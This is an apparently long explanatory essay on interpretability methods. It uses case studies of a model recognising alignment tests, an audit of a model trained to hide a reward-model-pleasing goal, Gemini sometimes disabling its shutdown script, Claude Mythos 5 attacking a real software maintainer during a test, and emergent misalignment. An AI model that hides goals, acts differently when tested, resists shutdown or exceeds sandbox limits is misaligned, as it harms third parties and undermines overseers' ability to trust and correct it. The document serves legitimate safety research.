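By September 2025, models that recognise tests had become a practical problem. When Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's results on the company's alignment tests were suspiciously good, and researchers used one direction in activation space to find out why. Other investigators have answered questions about a model's conduct by reading its written reasoning or by rerunning a scenario with one fact changed. None of them had a complete explanation of the model or needed a framework that joined component, data and training explanations.

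### A misalignment score of zero

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests unexpectedly dropped to 0% with Sonnet 4.5. Either the model was much better behaved than earlier models, or it was better at noticing when it was being tested. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic made a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda noted that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

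Anthropic needed to know whether to believe the 0%, and one intervention was enough to show that it should not. The rate without any awareness might be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness, or lower, because steering can have side effects. For example, an anti-sycophancy vector made a model less willing to agree with users who were right. Subtracting unrelated vectors for comparison helps to rule out such side effects, but we still can't infer from the 8% how often the model would misbehave with real users. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the model's training taught it to recognise tests.

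If the rate had stayed at 0%, that would have been only weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model might have recognised the tests through activations the vector did not affect. A partial explanation can undermine a safety claim much more easily than it can support one.

### A goal that researchers had planted

Nobody knew the right answer for Sonnet 4.5 in advance, but Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did know it for the model they trained in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained the model on invented documents about the faults of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's replies during training. One supposed fault was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these faults and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited faults it had encountered only in the documents,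 which showed that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model and tried to identify the cause, without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the goal. Between them they used sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the goal. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the goal.

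For the successful teams, it was enough to use one kind of clue to decide where to look for another. For example, a team that finds a feature responding to reward models can search the training data for a related phrase. The teams did not need to have one theory covering features, documents and behaviour, or to know how the model's parameters turned the goal into replies.

The game was easier than a real audit in one important way. The goal came from documents that described it, so there was evidence of it in the data. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have come from several training changes that each looked harmless, and there may have been no document describing it. The fourth team's failure suggests that relying on conversation alone is risky, but this was only one team, and it had less access as well as fewer methods.

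### A model that disabled its shutdown script

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studied a scenario in which models seemed to resist shutdown. The model worked through maths problems in a computer terminal, using a command to request each new one. It received a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model had access to the shutdown script, and models sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

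Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did not allow itself to be shut down, which looks like self-preservation but might have a more innocent cause. Component methods take a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In that reasoning, Gemini seemed confused. It could not both finish the problems it was given and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems.

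A clearer prompt could distinguish between the two explanations, because it should stop a confused model from resisting shutdown but not a model determined to keep running. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

The rewording is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning, which can leave out or misdescribe what led to its action. On its own, that reasoning gives researchers only a hypothesis. We still don't know why Gemini ever put maths problems ahead of an explicit request, and the results would also fit a weak preference for staying on that gave way to a clear order. But they are enough to show that this behaviour wasn't good evidence of a model fighting for its survival.

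### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

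One charitable explanation is that the model mistook its target for part of the exercise. The institute tested this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

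The replays are therefore evidence against two explanations for the attacks, that the model hadn't been told about the person and that it couldn't recognise the harm. They don't show whether the model believed the message. It might have disbelieved it, since a tester could easily have invented it, or believed it and attacked anyway, and the attack rate would be the same in either case. The difference matters a lot to an overseer, because disbelief might disappear in ordinary use but a willingness to attack despite believing the message would not. Looking inside the model might help distinguish the two, if researchers could find a reliable sign of whether it believed what it read.

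Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. This leaves the same ambiguity as in Sonnet 4.5's score, and more replays would not remove it.

### The simplest method that works

In each of these investigations, the possible answers predicted different results for a feasible experiment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think interpretability researchers should look for such situations. Their team used to try to reverse-engineer whole networks, an aim known in the field as ambitious interpretability, but now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a task on current models that shows whether they are making progress. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and develop complicated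 ones only if those fail.

The team came to this view partly through disappointment with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 trying to make them reproduce a model's activations more accurately with fewer active features. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. The researchers learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of input, because people could understand what it relied on. This was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning (removing a piece of knowledge from a model), and they were no better than simple steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested.

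Autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers have used them to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Autoencoders also helped in the search for the planted goal. The team concluded that people who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it, so it gave autoencoders a lower priority without dismissing them.

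Practical tasks can mislead researchers too. Suppose a lie detector responds only when a model explicitly states in its reasoning that it should lie. The detector will score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss every model that lies without stating this. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether success at the task still means progress on the real problem.

One commenter on their essay raised the more basic objection that nobody can plan the most important discoveries in this way. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that the objection may be right and want some researchers to follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do, because they enjoy it. The four cases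 can't show how a field should divide its effort, particularly since people are more likely to write up an investigation that worked.

Sometimes the simplest method has not involved explaining any of the model's components. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit behind GPT-4o's flattery or needed one to fix it. If Potts's reputation depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AIs trying to make the model fail. But Potts would also invest heavily in interpretability, because such tests will inevitably start to break down as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

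That worry is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. For years its main aim was to decompose networks into interpretable parts and describe how the parts work together. The team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these trends continue, the method that cleared up the shutdown case will work less often, and overseers will need to monitor activations directly.

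Lindsey also cites the growing need to investigate incidents, including the one in the UK institute's test. These investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context led to its decision. The team still does some basic research on how models reason and generalise, and it now describes models at several levels of abstraction.

The two teams reached similar priorities for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind's team emphasises what simple methods can do, while Lindsey emphasises what outside observers may soon be unable to see. They also work differently. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and to use a practical task mainly as a final check.

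Both teams have moved away from seeking a complete component-level explanation, but that is not an argument against unification. If anything, researchers have more reason to connect a network's parts with its training data when they are tracing the cause of an incident.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim in December 2025, partly by comparing two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, run the program, and guess from the results what to print next. Each run gives little information, and the programmer may build up a misleading picture. With a debugger, which inspects a program as it runs, the programmer may notice at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most where different explanations predict the same outward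 behaviour, for example when a model may be hiding its real aims.

The other argument is that future models may be very different from current ones, and developers who don't know why a safeguard works can't tell which changes to the model would break it. Gao compares relying on a safeguard they don't understand to changing a program's settings at random until the fault goes away.

This second argument is the better reply to the four cases. Each case concerned an existing model and a question that someone had already asked. One vector exposed a problem in Sonnet 4.5, but we can't tell from that result whether a similar vector would expose the problem in the next model.

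Gao argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, which critics often deny. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanations predict and see how much worse the model performs. They can also ablate everything outside a circuit to check that the circuit is enough to produce the behavior being explained. All existing methods score zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as their methods improve.

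Gao's evidence of progress comes from work on sparse circuits. In 2022 researchers found a circuit that completes sentences like the one in which Bob gives Ann a drink. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the blocks of neurons. Gao and colleagues trained new models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, they found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons. These circuits still worked when the researchers set everything else in the model to its average value over the pre-training data.

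Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the new models were designed to be easier to interpret. Neurons picked at random from these models are also much less clear than the ones in the circuits. Gao doesn't expect to build the largest models this way, but hopes that researchers could learn from a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, how to understand its successors.

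One commenter asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because a model absorbs far more detail from the world than anyone can hold in mind. Even if the person could take one question at a time, with no time limit, being certain of an answer would mean showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model makes it wrong, which would again require them to account for all that detail.

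The remaining option is to settle for good evidence instead of certainty, but the commenter had become less optimistic about this too. When researchers ablate a component, others sometimes compensate for the loss, and some attention heads suppress the answer that the rest of the network promotes. Both effects can make a convincing explanation wrong. The commenter also saw little reason to call the project ambitious if it aims only for good evidence. Even so, the commenter wanted most of the research Gao described to continue, because it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

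The two sides differ in more than how they describe their hopes. The hidden-structure problem matters a great deal for assurance, because a single overlooked cause can invalidate an assurance.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) gives full understanding a precise meaning. Hilton's group at the Alignment Research Center treats an explanation of a model as an estimate of how well the model performs, deduced from the model's structure instead of from trial runs. If we know only that a model has to choose between ten numbers, we can make a very crude deduction that its accuracy is 10%. A better explanation gives an estimate closer to the true accuracy.

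The obvious rival is to run the model on random inputs and count the right answers. With a true accuracy of p and N inputs, the average squared error of this method is

p(1 − p) / N

If a model is 90% accurate, testing it on 900 random inputs estimates that accuracy with a typical error of one percentage point. Sampling is therefore hard to beat for measuring average performance, but it is nearly useless for finding very rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure, whereas reasoning from the model's structure might reveal it.

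Hilton's standard for full understanding is stricter than matching the accuracy of sampling. We measure, in bits, how surprising the model's performance remains once we have the explanation, then add the surprise of any coincidences in the explanation's own calculations. Some surprise is unavoidable because training selected these parameters from a great many possible settings. By this standard, we fully understand the model if the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection.

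The group tried this on small networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. One of them has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters. Despite substantial effort, the researchers have not fully understood it. The largest model they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. For the 432-parameter model, Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough if deduction did even as well as sampling.

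These results are sobering for anyone who wants to require full understanding of AI before using it. Hilton does not conclude that researchers should give up, but thinks the ambitious side of the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

Much of the pessimism about full understanding began with neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts.

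*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that a famous neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars, was misread as mixing unrelated concepts. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now works at the AI start-up Goodfire. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons in InceptionV1 were hard to interpret because of faults in the network's architecture. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

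For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

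Many neurons that still seem to mix concepts make sense once we know how they developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This account combines a component explanation with a training explanation, and neither would be as convincing alone. Cammarata warns against relying too much on the percentages, because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single function.

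The essay received both great enthusiasm and sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton objected that it gave the public an unrealistic impression, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

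Two groups published more systematic evidence the following month. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, concluded in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The contexts are unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is the same. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

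These studies are some evidence for the idea, but they don't answer Hilton's objection, because a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain what the neurons do together. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Suppose a reply depends on 100 neurons, each with a 97% chance of having a correct description, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 descriptions are correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even if every description were correct, someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine, and Hilton's group could not fully do that for a network with only 16 neurons.

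Legible neurons can be useful before anyone can fully explain a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without using labelled examples. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also detected harmful text, generally better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

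## When has one kind of explanation of an AI model misled?

Shone and Dunlap steered a model through selected neurons. This approach relies on the idea that to change what a model knows or does, we should find the parts responsible and change those. The idea failed when researchers tested it on facts stored in language models.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which uses activation patching to find where a model stores a fact. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a 92% probability of coming next after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. If patching in the original activations of a few neighbouring layers restores the probability, those layers carry information about the fact. Meng and colleagues also introduced ROME, which changes a fact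 by making a small edit to the weights of one block of neurons. They used average tracing results to choose the block.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this choice fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gets right, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a falsehood at nine layers in turn. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the one ROME normally uses in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

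Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the results were similar with stricter measures of success, such as whether an edit survived a rewording of the prompt, and with another model and another way of locating facts. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts and strengthening them. Tracing was most useful when they trained the model to give the right answer to the same noisy prompt they had used for tracing, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

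Tracing may have correctly located the information. Hase and colleagues suggest that, because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. The mistake was to assume that the location of the information showed where an edit would work. Doctors before the arrhythmia trial made a similar mistake when they assumed that reducing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths.

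The reverse inference, from a successful edit to where a behavior is located, is also unsafe. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to pick out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Ordinary steering made the model more truthful when applied to these heads than to random ones, which suggested that the chosen heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible change for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning not restricted to particular heads. Five of 24 randomly picked single heads were just as effective on their own.

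Locating a fact may still help with changing it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that tracing tends to pick out the wrong part of the mechanism because it measures only effects on the model's output. When a model names an athlete's sport, some layers first look up the sport and add it to the representation of the athlete's name. Other components then extract it and turn it into an answer. Editing the extraction step can change the answer to one kind of question while leaving the fact available for other kinds.

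Guo and colleagues therefore trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations, and treated the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly as the lookup layers. They then fine-tuned only the neuron blocks in those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. On multiple-choice questions, a format not used for the edits, these models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models whose components were chosen in other ways. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back up to 63% of the forgotten facts when the edited components had been chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% when they were the lookup layers. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was much smaller when the edit covered every athlete in a sport, for example by changing every basketball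 player's sport to golf.

The remedy here was a better explanation of the same kind. Guo and colleagues needed to know what each group of layers contributed, not which documents had taught the models about the athletes.

Causal tracing still gives unstable results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 of the same model, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that write by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between the two was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other, so a method that works on one model may work poorly on another.

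It is hard to tell which localisation methods are right, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by specifying which parameters will store certain information before the model is trained on it.

Overseers who want to correct a model may not need to know precisely where the relevant knowledge is stored, because a small trial of the correction seems to predict its effects better. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast whether a steering vector would change a model's preference between two answers without damaging related knowledge or general abilities. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across three small models, forecasts that used information about the location, but no trial of the vector, scored between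 0.48 and 0.70. Once the researchers had also applied the vector weakly and measured the effect, forecasts for stronger doses scored between 0.77 and 0.85. These forecasts concerned changes in the probabilities of fixed answers, and steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones when the models wrote freely.

### A love of cats, hidden in numbers

Reading the training data can mislead people even more than locating a fact. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything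 about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

The same training data can affect two models very differently. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The model that started as a copy of that Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The other, a Llama model, named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Even a complete description of the number sequences could not explain this difference, because both models trained on the same ones.

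A toy model shows what is missing. Suppose a model has one parameter, w. It outputs the number 3w, and its preference for cats is 2w. The teacher has w = 1 and the student has w = 0. Training the student to output the teacher's number, 3, moves w to 1, so its preference for cats rises from 0 to 2 although the data never mention cats. The same training would lower the preference to −2, a dislike of cats, if the preference were −2w, and would leave it unchanged if it depended on a different parameter.

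In real models, a direction in activation space seems to largely play the role of w. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that an instruction to love an animal causes in the teacher's activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher was writing numbers, students trained on those numbers picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the shift to a model without the instruction, students trained on that model's numbers picked up the preference. Fine-tuning shifted the students' activations in a closely aligned direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

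This account helps predict which preferences students will acquire. Blank and colleagues extracted a steering vector for each of 16 animals and tested how well it changed the original model's favourite animal. The better an animal's vector worked, the more likely students were to acquire that preference from numbers (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and no student came to prefer those animals. The prediction needed both kinds of explanation, because the number lists alone do not show which preferences will transfer and the vectors alone do not show that a list of numbers can transfer anything.

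Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found that steering predicted transfer, but in their small models the relationship disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Questioning the teacher would therefore have revealed about as much as looking inside it. This was not true when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from the numbers it generated. In that case, teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference.

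The effect also depends on how developers train the student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. The effect appeared only when the size of this addition, called its rank, was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The test prompt also mattered. One group of students named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt from training, but in only 12.9% without one. An overseer who tested without the system prompt could easily have missed the preference.

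Tang and colleagues transferred preferences by fine-tuning all the weights of a small Pythia model with plain gradient descent. This is a counterexample both to Nief and colleagues, who concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA, and to Blank and colleagues, who thought that it required an optimiser that adapts the size of each parameter's steps. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs. A shared starting model therefore helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary, although Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested that it was. Among Pythia students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of the chosen animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, but 0.8 points when the two had different starting parameters and had seen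 their training data in a different order.

Skills can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, nearly the same as its control's 9.3%.

Part of the effect can come from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, but in OLMo models, only 5% to 36% did. A statistician might notice that a teacher overuses certain numbers, but couldn't tell from the numbers that they stand for elephants, or whether a given student would respond to them.

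Linking two explanations solved most of the puzzle. Blank and colleagues connected the data to the parameters at one point, the steering vector, without a general formula for scoring every example and component. Developers can use part of this link without interpretability methods, by recording which model wrote each piece of training data and taking extra care when that model is related to the one they are training.

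### From insecure code to robbing a bank

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

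Experiments with the data showed that the bad answers caused the change, since models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not become misaligned. A language model had written the bad answers, so they might have carried hidden traits, as the number lists did. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding bad answers still made the models broadly misaligned. This suggested that training was strengthening something the models already contained, but the data couldn't show what it was.

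To find out, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They recorded which features became more active after the bad fine-tuning, selected 1,000 of them, and steered the model with each one. The ten most effective included several for sarcasm and one for what they called a toxic persona. In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

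Wang and colleagues combined these findings into one explanation. During pre-training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the villain persona, which also affects answers on unrelated topics such as bank robbery. With only the data explanation, someone would have known which examples to remove, but not why they affected unrelated answers. The component explanation alone would have let them suppress the persona without knowing what had strengthened it.

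The combination also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, their tests detected misalignment only once 75% of the code, or 25% of the health advice, was bad. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, while the models still scored 0% on the tests. A developer who saw this would have reason to check the data before adding more of it. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main tests but was more deceptive in others.

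This warning was easier to find than most because the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. They also tried working without that knowledge, comparing activations only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the 100 features that had changed most, but someone would have had to notice them in that list.

Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on about as many correct health answers instead reduced it to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Neither repair required knowing about the persona features, since retraining on good examples is an obvious thing to try when bad examples caused the problem.

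OpenAI's repair may also be less reliable than it looked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick repair that turned out to depend largely on the length of the replies in the training data. When the lengths were equalised, further training could switch the models repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's repair had the same flaw, but a low misalignment score straight after retraining is weak evidence that the problem has gone for good. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates of misalignment can also misbehave in very different ways, so a single score can miss important differences between them.

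### Where did the villain come from?

Persona features might only describe models that have already gone wrong, without being part of the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this doubt by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features further back, as Chen, Luo and Pan had done for attention heads. Vetter's team found similar features in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text connected with them and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

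*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Vetter and colleagues in which the features seem to lead to misaligned behaviour mainly when the fine-tuning data have the form of instructions and responses or sound as if a model wrote them. The stories may supply the villain's character without being enough to make a chatbot act like it, so it doesn't follow that developers should delete the villains from the training data.

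We also need an explanation of training, because a model could in principle learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. *Follow the Gradient* also describes a proposal by Anna Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and achieves a lower loss. If so, the optimiser favours general misalignment even though the developers asked only for insecure code.

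Some researchers think the field has relied too heavily on components. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations based only on a model's internal representations, and examines how similar the fine-tuning data look to the original model. Others have found that the model and the data need to be considered together. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), some harmful examples caused much more misalignment than others, and which ones did depended on the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards.

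As with subliminal learning, the solution was to link different explanations. Wang and colleagues used controlled mixtures of data, an autoencoder, steering and a language model to grade the answers, and no single formalism covered all four. The most harmful examples differ between models, so a developer who has linked a dataset to a persona in one model would have to check that link again in another model.

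## Can a set of partial explanations justify trust in a model?

Suppose the developer confirms that the link holds in the new model and removes the data that strengthened the villain persona. That deals with one fault, but people need broader assurance before they trust the model with serious work. This need is the strongest argument for a single framework.

### Does assurance need a unified account?

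An advocate of unification can argue as follows:

1. Assurance concerns situations that nobody has tested.
2. A claim about such situations needs an account that leaves out no relevant cause.
3. Only an account that joins components, data and training leaves none out.
4. Therefore, assurance needs an account that joins all three.

The first premise follows from the definition of assurance, but some untested situations are much closer to the tested ones than others. If developers test a chatbot on a random sample of its real conversations, they can make a claim about the rest without explaining how it works. If it fails in none of N such tests, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N, which is one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. This is little help if people start to use the chatbot differently, if it can distinguish tests from real conversations, or if one failure in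 1,000 is far too many, as it is for catastrophic failures. The premise therefore holds where assurance matters most.

The second premise depends on what counts as relevant. Overseers who make a bounded claim, one about a stated failure under stated conditions, need to consider only the causes that could produce that failure. Sometimes they don't need to know these causes, because they can block every route to the harm. Snow could recommend moving water intakes without knowing what was in the sewage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests. Overseers don't need to understand a model's internal computation to know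 that it can't submit code to a real project without a connection.

People can also be wrong about whether a barrier works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A claim that relies on a barrier therefore needs evidence that the barrier works. That evidence is usually easier to get than a full account of the model, because people designed the barrier and can inspect it.

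A bounded claim is much harder to support when no barrier prevents harm and the claim is that a model capable of harm will not cause it. Someone then has to decide which causes are relevant, and may leave one out without knowing it. The researchers in the arrhythmia trial had confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but did not know that the drugs also had another effect.

The third premise is the weakest. Once training is over, the data and the optimiser can affect a reply only through the parameters. In the two-parameter model, anyone who knows that the parameters are 1 and 0.75 can calculate the output for every input without knowing about examples A and B. Likewise, a complete component explanation, together with the prompt, would cover every cause of a fixed model's replies. Nobody has such an explanation of a chatbot. While component explanations have large gaps, the training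 history is valuable evidence of what those gaps may contain, as it was for the teams who found the planted goal. This shows that the training history is useful, which is not enough to support the premise.

Combining the three kinds of explanation doesn't guarantee a complete account either. The hypothetical company with a single formula overlooked the notes its chatbot kept about users. An AI agent's behavior also depends on its tools, other agents and the people it deals with, and explanations of components, data and training don't cover these.

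The argument therefore fails for a finished model, but a version of it holds for models that developers will retrain, because the new data and training have not yet affected them. Anyone who wants to promise that the next version won't flatter its users has to know how the new data will change the parameters, which requires linking data to components.

### Several checks instead of one theory

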